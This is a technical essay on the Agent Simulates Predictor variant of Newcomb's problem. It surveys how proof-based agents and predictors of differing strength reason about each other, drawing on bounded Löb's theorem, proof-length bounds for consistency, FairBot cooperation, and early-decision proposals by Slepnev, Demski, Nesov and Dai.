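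Nesov looked for a way to keep the agent from learning the prediction. In his proposal, the predictor tries to prove A=1 and predicts A=2 if it fails. If the predictor's system is sound, Ω=1 then guarantees A=1. The agent takes both boxes if it proves Ω=1 within a fixed number of steps, a rule like the chicken rule but applied to the prediction. Such a proof would make the prediction wrong, so a sound predictor can return Ω=1 only if the agent does not find the proof in time. The agent might still be able to prove "if A=1 then Ω=1", which is enough for it to prefer one box.

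Wei Dai objected that the rule cannot keep the agent from finding the proof. If the predictor returns Ω=1, this can be proved by going through the predictor's run step by step, and the length of that proof is proportional to the running time. An agent that examines all proofs up to that length must find it. With such an agent, the rule only ensures that the predictor never returns Ω=1, so the large box stays empty. Nesov replied that he meant the agent to decide early, before its search is long enough to simulate the predictor.

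### What the agent proves about taking one box

In Case 2, the agent proves "if A=1 then U=$0". The implication "if A=1 then U=$1,000,000" is also true, because its antecedent is false, but PA does not prove it. If it did, the agent's search for a proof of it would have succeeded, and the agent would have chosen A=1 and received $1,000,000 from an empty box, which is impossible.

The commenter who pointed out that the agent's formal system does not prove the predictor's system consistent found this one-sided result worrying, even if taking both boxes is right here. The commenter contrasted it with a system that spuriously proves both implications or proves neither. If PA proved both, the cause could be a proof of A≠1, from which any payoff follows. If it proved neither, the agent would have no proven payoff that counts against taking one box. Instead, PA proves exactly one payoff for taking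 one box, and that payoff counts against doing so.

The proof of "if A=1 then U=$0" depends on Ω=2, which is true and which PA establishes by going through the predictor's run. Because the proof doesn't depend on A≠1, it isn't spurious in the sense that the chicken rule guards against. The agent's formal system can therefore be sound, and its search free of spurious proofs, while the payoff it finds for one box is still $0. Yet a program consisting only of "return 1" would get $1,000,000 from the same kind of predictor, because ZFC proves in a few lines that this program takes one box.

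## What must a weaker predictor assume to prove what the agent will do?

The program "return 1" is easy to predict because it stops immediately. A proof-based agent may run for far longer than a weak predictor can simulate. The predictor then has to prove what the agent's search will find without running the search, which requires an assumption about the agent's formal system.

### Writing out the run

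The record of a program's run can serve as a proof of its result, and LaVictoire took the length of such a proof to be roughly proportional to the number of steps. A commenter on his post replied that the length grows faster if one counts symbols instead of lines. The obvious proof describes the program's memory after each step. Since the memory may hold about t symbols after t steps, the descriptions for a run of T steps add up to 1+2+...+T, or about T²/2 symbols. For a run of a million steps, that is about 500 billion symbols. The commenter was unsure how many extra lines each step requires, but expected the total to be polynomial in T, meaning that it stays below some fixed power of T.

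Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, sketches a way to shorten the proof by dividing the memory into small blocks and the run into short periods. During each period the machine works within two neighbouring blocks, so the proof only has to record what those blocks contain at the end of the period. The proof's total length is then roughly proportional to the number of steps. Such a proof still takes about as much computation as the run itself, which is too much for a predictor far weaker than the agent.

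LaVictoire's lemma avoids this cost, because ZFC only has to prove that such a proof exists.

### What the agent will find and what it will not

A weak predictor can instead reason from the agent's source code about the proofs that the agent examines. Some claims of this sort have short proofs. To show that the agent will find a particular proof of 500 symbols, the predictor writes the proof down, checks each line, and checks that 500 is below the agent's limit. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, treats it as a basic fact that even a weak formal system can verify a given proof using a number of symbols polynomial in the proof's length. If that number were the square of the length, the predictor would need about 250,000 symbols for the 500-symbol proof.

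Showing that the agent will find no better proof is much harder, because the claim covers every string within the agent's limit. One can check the strings one at a time, but their number grows exponentially with the limit, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* about the same kind of check. A short proof has to rule out every better proof at once, which requires a general fact about the formal system, such as its consistency or soundness.

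Suppose an agent examines all PA proofs of up to 1,000 symbols, and a predictor can write at most a million symbols. The predictor uses a fixed procedure to construct one particular proof about agents of this type. It can't write out the agent's run, because with an alphabet of 20 symbols the agent goes through about 10^1301 strings. It also can't search all proofs of up to a million symbols, because that would take far more work than the agent does.

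(It is an open question how much slower finding a proof must be than writing one. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how fast a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. He thought that n or n² steps, up to a constant factor, might be enough. Buss points out that this would imply P=NP, the claim that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly.)

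A proof that records the predictor's whole run would not fit into 1,000 symbols. Suppose the agent instead runs the predictor directly, which takes little of its computing power, and gets the result r. The agent then looks for proofs of statements of the form "if Ω=r and A=a then U=u" and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. Let X be the amount in the large box if Ω=r. The genuine proofs give a payoff of X for taking one box and X+$1,000 for taking both. They use only the world program, and we can assume that each fits into 1,000 symbols.

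The predictor can now argue much as it does in Slepnev's model:

1. The predictor stops once it has written a million symbols. The agent's simulation therefore ends with some result r, and Ω=r.
2. The agent finds the proof of "if Ω=r and A=2 then U=X+$1,000". It therefore takes an action for which it has proved a payoff of at least X+$1,000.
3. Suppose that A=1. The agent must then have found a proof of "if Ω=r and A=1 then U=Y", where Y is at least X+$1,000.
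4. With Ω=r and A=1, the world program pays only X. The statement in step 3 is therefore false, even though PA proves it in at most 1,000 symbols.
5. If PA has no such proof of a false statement, then A=2.

The predictor can establish steps 1 to 4 from the source code with little computation. To conclude that A=2, it must also assume that PA is sound for statements about payoffs, but only for proofs of up to 1,000 symbols.

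A predictor that assumes PA is consistent, rather than sound, needs its assumption to cover much longer proofs. Consistent systems can prove false statements, so this predictor also has to show that PA would prove a contradiction if it proved the false statement in step 3. PA would do so because it can prove Ω=r, A=1 and U=X from the record of the run. That record includes the agent's entire search, so the proof of the contradiction has at least about 10^1301 symbols, or roughly 10^2602 with the simpler bookkeeping. The predictor must assume that PA is consistent up to that length, although the agent never examines a proof of more than 1,000 symbols.

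### How long are a system's proofs of its own consistency?

By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency. But for any particular number n, it can prove Con(n), the statement that no PA proof of n or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction. Whether a predictor with PA's axioms can use Con(n) depends on the length of the shortest proof of Con(n).

Harvey Friedman showed in an unpublished 1979 manuscript that any proof of Con(n) in the system itself has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. *Goedel's Second* (Friedman 2017) repeats the argument, which adapts Gödel's proof by using a sentence φ that amounts to "φ has no proof of m or fewer symbols". Let h(m) be the number of symbols PA needs to verify that a given proof of m symbols exists, and let n be slightly larger than h(m).

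1. Suppose that φ had a proof of m or fewer symbols. PA could verify this within h(m) symbols, and would thereby prove that φ is false. Together, the two proofs would give a contradiction within n symbols.
2. PA is consistent, so φ has no proof of m or fewer symbols.
3. PA can carry out the reasoning in step 1. It therefore has a short proof of "if Con(n), then φ".
4. Adding a few lines to a proof of Con(n) thus gives a proof of φ. Since every proof of φ has more than m symbols, every proof of Con(n) must have nearly m symbols or more.

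If h(m) is m², this gives a lower bound of about √n. Friedman used the verification step twice in his manuscript and got the fourth root of n. He now thinks that h(m), the effort of verification, is close to m, which would raise the bound almost to n. Pudlák had already improved it to about n/(log n)² in 1987, for systems with a rule that lets one name an object after proving that it exists. For n equal to a million, ignoring constant factors, the fourth root is about 32, the square root is 1,000, and Pudlák's bound is about 2,500.

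Friedman had also asked whether proofs of Con(n) can have polynomial length, and Pudlák proved in 1986 that they can. His method uses partial truth definitions, which are formulas that pick out the true statements of arithmetic up to a given complexity. PA has such a formula for every level of complexity, but none that covers all true statements of arithmetic. A proof of n symbols contains only statements of limited complexity, so PA can show that its axioms are true, that each rule preserves truth, and hence that the proof cannot end in 0=1. Pudlák reports that this gives polynomial bounds for PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. For some systems with finitely many axioms, the bound is proportional to n.

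These proofs become very short if one adds the axiom "PA is consistent". The axiom covers every length, so one obtains Con(n) by substituting the number n. Most of the proof's length then comes from writing n, which takes about log n symbols in binary. In an exchange about whether PA has a proof of 0=1 with fewer than 2^1000 symbols, Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, cited Pudlák's lower bound of n/(log n)² for proofs without this axiom. For n=2^1000, this is about 10^295 symbols, up to a constant factor. With the axiom, a fixed number of symbols plus about a thousand binary digits is enough.

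### Three predictors with different axioms

The predictor in the example could use PA, PA with the axiom "PA is consistent", or ZFC. Let L be the agent's limit, which was 1,000 symbols in the example.

A predictor with PA's own axioms can use partial truth definitions and Pudlák's method to show that every line of a short proof, including the last, is true. This establishes the limited soundness that the predictor needs. The resulting PA proof of A=2 has length polynomial in L.

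But this proof cannot be much shorter than L. Suppose PA had a proof of A=2 with half as many symbols as the agent's limit. The agent could extend it by a few lines to a proof of "if Ω=r and A=1 then U=$5,000,000", because A=1 contradicts A=2. It would then act on this payoff or a higher one, and the world program pays neither. PA could use the record of the run to disprove the payoff the agent acted on, so PA would be inconsistent. The same argument excludes a short proof of A=1. PA's proof of the agent's choice must therefore be too long for the agent to examine, or at least to extend within its limit.

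The other two predictors avoid this restriction because the agent does not search proofs in their systems. A predictor with the axiom "PA is consistent" can argue that the false payoff would lead to a contradiction. The axiom rules out contradictions of any length, including this one, which would have at least 10^1301 symbols. The number 20^1000 fits into the budget because it has 4,322 binary digits, and a formula that defines it can be shorter still. The ZFC predictor can argue more simply that the agent's proof in step 3 cannot end in a false statement, because ZFC proves that PA is sound.

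| Predictor's axioms | How it excludes a better payoff for one box | Length of its proof of A=2 |
|---|---|---|
| PA | shows that the lines of short PA proofs are true | at least nearly L, at most polynomial in L |
| PA plus "PA is consistent" | derives a contradiction in PA from the false payoff | a constant plus about log L |
| ZFC | applies the soundness of PA | a constant plus about log L |

For L=1,000, the bounds do not show whether the PA predictor can prove A=2 within its budget of a million symbols. A proof of length 100×L would fit, at 100,000 symbols, but one of length L³ would need a billion. Friedman calls the state of such concrete numbers "rather unclear" and notes that they are very sensitive to the details of the formal system. The proofs in the other two systems also have a constant part that must fit into the budget, but it does not grow with the agent's limit.

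The difference is clearer if L is a billion. The PA predictor would then need a proof of nearly a billion symbols or more, so it cannot prove either A=1 or A=2, and it leaves the large box empty by default. The other two predictors only have to replace 1,000 with a billion in their arguments, which adds a few symbols. They prove A=2 and also leave the box empty. The agent gets $1,000 with all three predictors, although only two of them prove what it will do.

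The predictor in Slepnev's model needs its extra axiom for the same reason, since its search is far shorter than the agent's.

If the predictor instead fills the large box by default, and leaves it empty only when it proves A=2, then a predictor that reasons better can make this agent worse off. When L is a billion, the PA predictor doesn't prove A=2, so it fills the box. The agent calculates this, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The predictors with stronger axioms still prove A=2 and leave the large box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

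Consistency is enough here because the agent's search ends. In LaVictoire's second case, the agent has a halting oracle and may act because some search never succeeds, and PA may be unable to prove that the search fails. PA could then prove something false about the agent without contradicting itself, so LaVictoire's predictor relies on PA's soundness instead.

A predictor may also have weaker axioms than the agent. If the agent uses PA plus "PA is consistent" and the predictor uses only PA, the predictor can no longer show that every line of the agent's proofs is true, because one of those lines may be the extra axiom. Pudlák conjectures that in such cases the weaker system has no proofs of length polynomial in n that the stronger system cannot derive a contradiction in n or fewer symbols. No one has proved this conjecture, and a proof would also prove that P≠NP.

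The conjecture does not extend to every axiom that PA cannot prove. Freund and Pakhomov consider "slow consistency", a weakened form of the claim that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove slow consistency, but it has proofs of length polynomial in n that PA with slow consistency yields no contradiction in a proof of at most n symbols. So how long a weaker predictor's proofs must be depends on which extra axiom the agent has.

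### Löb's theorem and programs that predict each other

For any fixed length, PA can prove that its proofs up to that length are correct. Löb's theorem explains why it cannot prove this for all lengths at once. If PA proves "if PA proves p, then p", then PA proves p. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis. If PA could prove that any PA proof of the hypothesis would be correct, it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

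The same theorem lets two programs that search for proofs about each other reach a good outcome. Critch studies the Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that can read each other's source code. Each program either cooperates or defects. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In earlier work, programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so even adding a comment to one program's code would make them defect.

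Critch's program FairBot searches for a proof, of up to k symbols, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Against a program that always cooperates, it soon finds a proof. Two copies of FairBot also cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch put this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists. All of them either expected both searches to end without a proof and both copies to defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

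The proof requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, because the original theorem sets no limit on the proof that it guarantees. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on the length of proofs. Critch's bounded theorem has three conditions:

- The formal system can represent computable functions, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations in proofs.
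- The limit f(k) grows fast enough. It must eventually exceed the cost of verifying a proof whose length is any fixed multiple of log k. Critch expects that in practical systems this cost is proportional to the length of the proof, so any f(k) that grows faster than log k would do.
- The system proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true.

The system then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. To see why, choose a length g(k) that grows faster than log k but is small enough that verifying a proof of g(k) symbols takes far fewer than f(k). Let ψ(k) be a sentence equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The argument goes as follows:

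1. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. The system can verify that this proof exists. Combining the proof with its verification gives a proof of p(k), which has fewer than f(k) symbols if k is large.
2. By the third condition, p(k) is then true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). This is what ψ(k) states, so the system has proved ψ(k). It has done so for all large k in a single proof of fixed length.
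4. Substituting a particular k into this general proof gives a proof of ψ(k) with about log k symbols. For large k, this is less than g(k).
5. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows by steps 1 and 2.

For two copies of FairBot, let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of p(k) with at most k symbols, so the third condition holds with f(k)=k, which grows much faster than log k. Neither copy has to cooperate first, because a short proof that they cooperate exists and both find it. FairBot is also safe from exploitation, because if its opponent defects, no proof of the opponent's cooperation exists in a sound system, and FairBot defects too.

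The two programs need not be copies or have the same limit. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof, within a suitable limit, that its opponent cooperates. The limit must allow for the length of the opponent's code, because a proof about the opponent must refer to that code. Critch shows that any two fair programs cooperate if both their limits exceed some threshold. Two such programs would cooperate even if one searched a million times further than the other, so a difference in computing power does not by itself prevent a good outcome.

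The ASP predictor can be fair in this sense if filling the large box counts as cooperation. It fills the box if it finds a proof of A=1 and leaves it empty otherwise. But the agent is not fair. A fair agent would take one box if it found a proof of Ω=1, but the agents in the examples above take both in that case, because this adds $1,000.

Only the third condition therefore fails. It requires one proof, covering all limits, that if the agent can prove Ω=1 then A=1. For any particular limit the implication may be true, because the large box is empty and a sound system has no proof of Ω=1. But the agent's code does not guarantee it, since the same code would take both boxes if the agent found such a proof. Longer searches do not help, because the conditions on length are easy to meet.

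One fair agent for ASP takes one box if it finds a proof of Ω=1, and otherwise takes both. If the predictor is also fair and the limits are large enough, Critch's theorem gives A=1 and Ω=1, so the agent gets $1,000,000. This holds even if the agent searches far enough to prove the prediction from the record of the predictor's run. The agent can prove both Ω=1 and A=1 without running into the spurious payoffs of the earlier agents, because it never compares payoffs.

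The agent takes one box because its programmer chose that rule. An agent that compared payoffs would take both boxes once it had proved that the large box is full. The rule also costs the agent $1,000 if the predictor fills the box regardless of what the agent does. FairBot has the same weakness: it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting.

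## Can the agent decide early enough to be predicted?

The agents that lose the million all search long enough to calculate the prediction and then act on it. An agent that stopped sooner could still compare payoffs, and its decision might be simple enough for the predictor to work out. The agent would need a rule for when to stop, and that rule should also work in other problems, where a longer search leads to better decisions.

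### Choosing within N steps

*“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* reprints an April 2010 message in which Wei Dai described a simple case. The predictor simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and fills the large box only if the simulation returns A=1 by then. The agent has 10^200 steps to make its actual choice. Dai thought that UDT does badly here because it computes for too long, though he was unsure whether it fails in Drescher's problem for the same reason. In March 2012 Slepnev studied the general version, the limited predictor problem, and gave Dai much of the credit.

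The program "return 1" gets the $1,000,000 for all but the smallest values of N. But it would also return 1 in a world that pays more for A=2, so it is a poor decision theory. Slepnev wanted an agent that works out what each action pays from the world program within N steps. He allowed a lower bound on N so that the agent has time to read the problem.

The agent cannot learn the prediction early by simulating the predictor, because the predictor's run includes a simulation of the agent. It can only wait. Once it has run for more than N steps, it can prove that the simulation timed out and the large box is empty, and its best option is then to take both boxes for $1,000.

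With a halting oracle, the agent easily finishes in time. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* hands all its proof searches to the oracle, which answers at once. With two actions and four possible payoffs, it asks at most two questions for the chicken rule and eight about payoffs. If each question takes 100 steps to write down, the whole run takes little more than 1,000 steps. Suppose that N is 10,000 and that the predictor can run the agent's code with its oracle calls. Then the agent's formal system S proves the following:

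1. The agent finishes within N steps, whatever the oracle answers.
2. The simulation therefore finishes too and returns the agent's choice, so Ω=A.
3. Taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

The agent takes one box. But the predictor consults the same oracle, so it is short only of steps and not of search power.

### When the search outlasts the predictor

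Without an oracle, the agent has to do the searching itself. Slepnev found that it then fails for most values of N. His argument concerns large, algorithmically random values, meaning that no program much shorter than N's binary digits can output N. Most numbers are random in this sense. For example, there are 2^999 numbers with exactly 1,000 binary digits, but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so these programs can output fewer than one in 500 of those numbers.

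Suppose N is a random 1,000-bit number, so it is at most 2^1000 − 1, or about 10^301. The predictor's source code needs about 1,000 bits to specify N, because N has no shorter description. A proof about the world program must contain that program, including the predictor, so the proof is longer than 1,000 bits. An exhaustive search tries all the shorter strings first. There are 2^1000 − 1 strings of fewer than 1,000 bits, counting the empty one, which is at least as many as N. Even at one step per string, the agent uses up its N steps before it reaches a string long enough to be the proof. The predictor then gives up and leaves the large box empty.

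This argument depends heavily on the agent searching exhaustively. The proof might be only 5,000 bits long, and writing it down would take a negligible fraction of 10^301 steps. If Gödel guessed correctly that a proof of n symbols can be found in about n² steps, the agent would need about 25 million steps and would finish in plenty of time.

An agent could also keep N out of the search by looking for one short proof that covers every limit above some bound. It would then check that the N in the source code exceeds that bound, which takes a few thousand steps. The agent would first have to recognise which part of the world program to treat as a variable. That is easy in this example, but Slepnev's agent has no general method for it.

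### An agent that allows for its own running time

A large N can also have a very short definition. One reader of Slepnev's post gave the example of 3^^^3, a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s. Slepnev had a positive result for such cases.

He started from the agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, which derives its search limit from the problem instead of having the programmer fix one:

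1. Search through proofs in order of length until there is a proven payoff for every action. Let L be the length of the longest proof needed.
2. Search all proofs of up to f(L) symbols, where f(L)=10^L, for a proof of A≠a. If there is one, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest payoff.

Step 2 is the chicken rule with a length limit. If the first search stopped at a spurious payoff for an action, the much longer second search would normally also find the genuine payoff for that action. Finding both would trigger the rule, which cannot happen if PA is consistent. This protection fails if the genuine proof is exponentially longer than a spurious one, though the post reports no known problem where that happens.

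For the limited predictor, Slepnev included the agent's running time in the statements it tries to prove. Let g(L) be an upper bound on the time both searches take if the first ends at length L. The agent looks for proofs of "if A=a and the agent finishes within g(L) steps, then U=u". The genuine proof for one box assumes that A=1 and that the agent finishes within g(L) steps. If g(L) is less than N, the simulation finishes and returns 1, so the large box is full and U=$1,000,000. The agent then returns 1 within g(L) steps, which makes both assumptions true. It therefore succeeds whenever N is larger than g(L), where L is the length of the genuine proof.

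The bound g(L) is enormous. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 20^(10^L) strings of up to 10^L symbols. This is doubly exponential, because L stands in an exponent that is itself in an exponent. If the genuine proof has 10,000 symbols, g(L) is a number with more than 10^10,000 digits. Whether N can exceed g(L) depends on how compactly the predictor's source code defines N:

- *Ordinary digits.* The proof quotes them all, so L is at least the number of digits. N is then less than 10^L, which is far below g(L), and the agent fails.
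- *A single exponential, N=10^k, with k written out in d digits.* L is more than d, and k is less than 10^d. So N is less than 10^(10^d), which is again below g(L), and the agent fails.
- *A triple exponential, such as N=10^(10^(10^5)).* The definition takes only a few symbols, so L can stay at 10,000. N has about 10^100,000 digits, many more than g(L), and the agent succeeds.

The agent spends most of this time guarding against spurious proofs. In the comments on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, a reader asked why f has to grow so fast. The reply was that f(L)=L+1 should work in practice, and that the faster growth was mainly for reassurance and to make the agent's behaviour easier to prove. With f(L)=3L and a proof of 10,000 symbols, g(L) would be only about 10^39,000, and N=10^50,000 would be large enough. A more cautious agent is therefore harder to predict in time, at least for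 a predictor that runs it.

Another reader doubted that the agent has to mention its running time, since any proof about this predictor must take the time limit into account somewhere. Slepnev was not certain either. A proof of "if A=1 then U=$1,000,000" on its own must show that the agent will stop before N steps, and hence that its search will succeed by a certain proof length. The agent may easily prove a statement without having an equally short proof that it will do so. Slepnev's version assumes in the antecedent that the agent meets the time limit, and the agent then has to meet it.

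He saw this as one case of a program controlling facts about its own run as well as its output. In principle, a program could waste time on purpose, or run for an even number of steps, if the payoff depended on that. The limited predictor problem is easier because returning the same answer sooner never hurts, so the agent doesn't have to compare different running times.

In ASP, a short run helps the agent only if it lets the predictor prove that A=1. One reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* thought that the agent's second search ruled this out, because the agent would also find any short proof of A=1 and then return 2. Slepnev replied that the predictor has a stronger formal system, in which some statements have short proofs that don't exist in the agent's system. He agreed that this agent fails in ASP, but hoped that another might succeed by looking for proofs of a different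 form.

### A predictor that searches for proofs

Abram Demski later analysed early choice against a predictor of this kind. The predictor uses PA plus Con(PA), the axiom that PA is consistent. It has time T1 to search for a proof of A=1, and it fills the large box only if it finds one. The agent reasons in PA and has a much longer time, T2.

Suppose that the agent doesn't use all of this time but searches only for T0, which is far less than T1, and then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. If T0 is long enough for some interesting proofs, the agent can reason as follows:

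1. Suppose that A=1. The agent stops after about T0 steps, so the record of its run gives a fairly short PA proof of A=1.
2. PA plus Con(PA) contains all of PA's axioms, so this is also a proof in the predictor's system.
3. The predictor has enough time to find it, so it fills the large box.
4. Taking one box therefore yields $1,000,000.

The predictor fills the box if it proves A=1, whatever else its axioms imply, so the agent doesn't have to know whether those axioms are true. The agent also won't find a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it did, it would take both boxes, and the predictor must have proved A=1 about an agent that took both. This is impossible because PA plus Con(PA) is sound. The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

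The early agent may well fail to prove any payoff for taking both boxes, because to prove that this yields only $1,000, it would have to show that the predictor won't mistakenly prove A=1. It should therefore ignore any action without a proven payoff, as Slepnev's first agent does.

The predictor's search method determines how far below T1 the agent must stop. Suppose the agent runs for 1,000 steps and the proof recording its run is a million symbols long. A predictor that tries every string over a 20-symbol alphabet needs about 20^1,000,000 steps, or 10^1,301,030, to reach that proof. A predictor that starts by running the agent and writing down the record could reach it in a few million steps.

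### Early enough and late enough

An agent that always stops at T0 gets the million in ASP, but it will miss any payoff that takes longer to prove, such as a $1,000,000 reward whose shortest proof takes 2×T0 to find. Demski saw no way to use the search up to T0 to pick a policy that stops early in ASP and thinks longer where that helps.

Ideally, the agent would reason: "If I stop now and take one box, the predictor can prove it, and I get $1,000,000. If I go on, the predictor can't prove what I will do, and I get at most $1,000. So I should stop now." For this, the agent has to reach a point in its search that meets two conditions:

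- It is still early enough for the agent to prove that the predictor could prove its choice if it chose now.
- It is late enough for the agent to have checked that the predictor reaches no false conclusions in the time it has. Otherwise the agent can't rule out that it would find a full large box after thinking longer, and could take both.

Demski thinks the bounded version of Löb's theorem makes it very unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions. He gave no proof of this, but the theorem does rule out the simplest way of meeting the second condition. Suppose PA had a single proof, covering all search lengths, that the predictor is right whenever it proves A=1. The predictor can use any PA proof within its limit, so PA would have proved that A=1 is true whenever PA has a proof of it within that limit. By the bounded theorem, PA would then have a short proof of A=1. An agent that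 found this proof would take both boxes, so PA would be inconsistent.

The agent might instead check the predictor only for proofs of one particular length, say 1,000 symbols. PA can do this for its own proofs, but the check is itself a long proof, and the predictor's extra axiom can only make it harder. If the check takes a proof of 500 symbols, an exhaustive search needs about 10^650 steps to reach it. But if the predictor can write at most 1,000 symbols, the agent has to stop within about 1,000 steps for the record of its run to fit. By the time the agent could trust the predictor, it would have run far too long to be predicted.

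This comparison assumes that the predictor's proof is the record of the run. The predictor might have a much shorter proof, as it does in Slepnev's model, where a few lines prove that an agent with an enormous search takes both boxes. To prove Demski's conjecture, one would have to rule out an agent that runs for a long time and compares payoffs, but can still be shown by a short proof to take one box. Demski expects the obstacle to be specific to proof search, and thinks that an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs quite likely has a suitable moment to decide.

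### Making time part of the choice

The reader who asked Slepnev in 2011 about proofs longer than N symbols suggested, as a remedy, letting a proof use its own length as a premise, so that the payoff it establishes could depend on that length. The agent might then prove that acting on too long a proof yields $1,000 or nothing, while acting on a shorter one yields $1,000,000, and so choose the shorter one. The reader was not sure this was correct, and Slepnev replied that his formalization could not do this.

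His agent for the limited predictor problem does something similar with its running time. The step is harder in ASP because the agent has to prove that long proofs lead to a low payoff, which again means proving that the predictor won't fill the large box for an agent that then takes both. The agent can settle the question by simulating the predictor, but then it also knows how much the large box holds, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 however long the proof is.

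Dai had proposed a more radical change in January 2011, in a message that *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* also reprints. He considered a Prisoner's Dilemma between two UDT agents, one with 10^100 steps and the other with 3^^^3. While the larger agent works out the consequences of cooperating, it is likely to simulate the smaller one and so come across a proof of what the smaller one will do. It then defects. Dai called this "unintentional simulation".

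In his view, the weaker agent should rewrite itself as a program K instead of choosing directly between cooperating and defecting. K simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within some time limit. The stronger agent can still simulate the weaker one, but it learns that it will face defection unless it also becomes K, so it rewrites itself as K.

Dai calls the theory behind this UDT2. The agent chooses which program to become and how long to think before it does so. At regular intervals it interrupts its reasoning and estimates what would happen if it became each possible program at that moment. It can also choose to think for another period and then estimate again. In ASP, such an agent might notice at an early interruption that becoming "return 1" is worth $1,000,000 and that thinking longer is worth less.

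Dai believed that UDT2 solves both ASP and his own problem with 10^100 steps, but he skipped the details. He wrote that he did not know how to formulate the theory precisely, and when he reposted the message he was no longer very happy with it. UDT2 gets its estimates from the same unspecified "mathematical intuition" as his first theory. If a proof search supplied them instead, the agent would have to prove at an early interruption that waiting is worse, and Demski thinks it can't do that in time.

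### Predictable on purpose

Stopping early makes the agent predictable, but in some problems the agent does better by being hard to predict. In another of Dai's examples, a predictor spends 10^100 steps, using whatever shortcuts it can find, predicting which of a million boxes the agent will choose. It puts $1,000,000 in every box except that one. The agent has 10^100 + 10^50 steps but doesn't have the predictor's source code. An agent that quickly picks a box by a simple rule may well get the only empty one. Always deciding early is therefore no better as a general policy than always thinking for as long as possible.

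Nesov treats both kinds of problem with a device from the halting problem. No predictor can determine for every program whether it ever stops, because a program could simulate the predictor, find the prediction about itself, and do the opposite. Nesov calls this a diagonal step, and an agent can use it against any predictor that it has the code and the time to simulate. In Dai's example, the agent could use the source code to simulate the predictor for 10^100 steps, then use the remaining 10^50 to pick a different box.

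If a predictor announces only what it has proved, and its system is sound, a diagonal step can leave it without a proof rather than make it wrong. The chicken rule works this way against the agent's own formal system. For a bounded agent, the rule has to cover proofs up to some length. One reader objected that this length is part of the agent's code, so raising it could also lengthen the proofs the rule is meant to cover. The objection doesn't affect Newcomb's problem, where the proofs of the two payoffs never refer to the agent's code. Nesov accepted that the objection could matter in other problems.

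In ASP, Nesov's agent applies the diagonal step to the prediction, taking both boxes if it proves Ω=1 within M steps. Slepnev asked whether the predictor wouldn't then predict A=2. Nesov replied that the rule only has to stop the agent from proving Ω=1 outright, not from proving that A=1 implies Ω=1. He sees the same pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither agent should prove outright that it will cooperate, but each can prove that if it cooperates, the other will too.

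Nesov intended M to be very small compared with what the agent could compute, so M has much the same role as Demski's T0. Someone still has to choose M, and the agent may not find the conditional proof that quickly. Nesov listed formalizing the proposal and proving that both programs settle on one box as an open problem.

Dai also asked how the agent should know which parts of the world to make unpredictable. Nesov suggested that it might make all sorts of events unpredictable, as long as they stay predictable given an assumption about its own choice. He thought this might even be what it means to control an event. On this view, the agent controls the large box if it can prove neither Ω=1 nor Ω=2, but can prove that Ω=1 if it takes one box and that Ω=2 if it takes both.

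In a later exchange with Demski, a commenter noted that the chicken rule cuts every connection it can between the agent and its predictors, including useful ones. The commenter wanted an agent that predictably picks a policy, keeping the connections that help it and cutting those that hurt. Demski agreed and argued for making this choice as early as possible, because an agent can decide early to wait, but once it has waited it can't go back and decide earlier.

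The commenter saw a difficulty with this. To pick a policy, the agent has to know what would happen under the policies it rejects. Proof-based agents get this information by keeping their own choice unprovable, but here the choice of policy is supposed to be predictable. Demski proposed using the chicken rule again at this earlier stage, although he expected versions of the same problems to return.

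## What should “if I take one box” mean when the prediction can be calculated?

To choose an action or a policy, an agent has to compare what it will do with things it will not do. This is especially awkward in ASP, where the agent can calculate what the predictor does. Suppose an agent loses the million, so that A=2 and Ω=2, and the predictor reached its answer by proving A=2 in ZFC. What would the payoff have been if A had been 1?

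Both programs are fixed, so the supposition A=1 is false, and some other fact has to change with it. One can fill in the rest in two ways:

- *Ω=2 and U=$0.* The predictor's run ends just as the agent calculated, but the predictor has now proved a false statement from sound axioms.
- *Ω=1 and U=$1,000,000.* The prediction is still correct, but the predictor's program has returned something that its code does not produce.

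Neither of these is logically possible, yet the choice between them determines whether taking one box looks $1,000 worse than taking two or $999,000 better. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask what the world would look like if any deterministic program in a deterministic world took an action other than the one it actually takes. They argue that "maximize expected utility" is an incomplete instruction without an answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, lists this as an open problem.

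### Holding the calculated prediction fixed

The simplest rule is to leave Ω at its calculated value and change only A. As in Drescher's argument, the agent's choice then affects only whether it gets the $1,000, so it takes both boxes.

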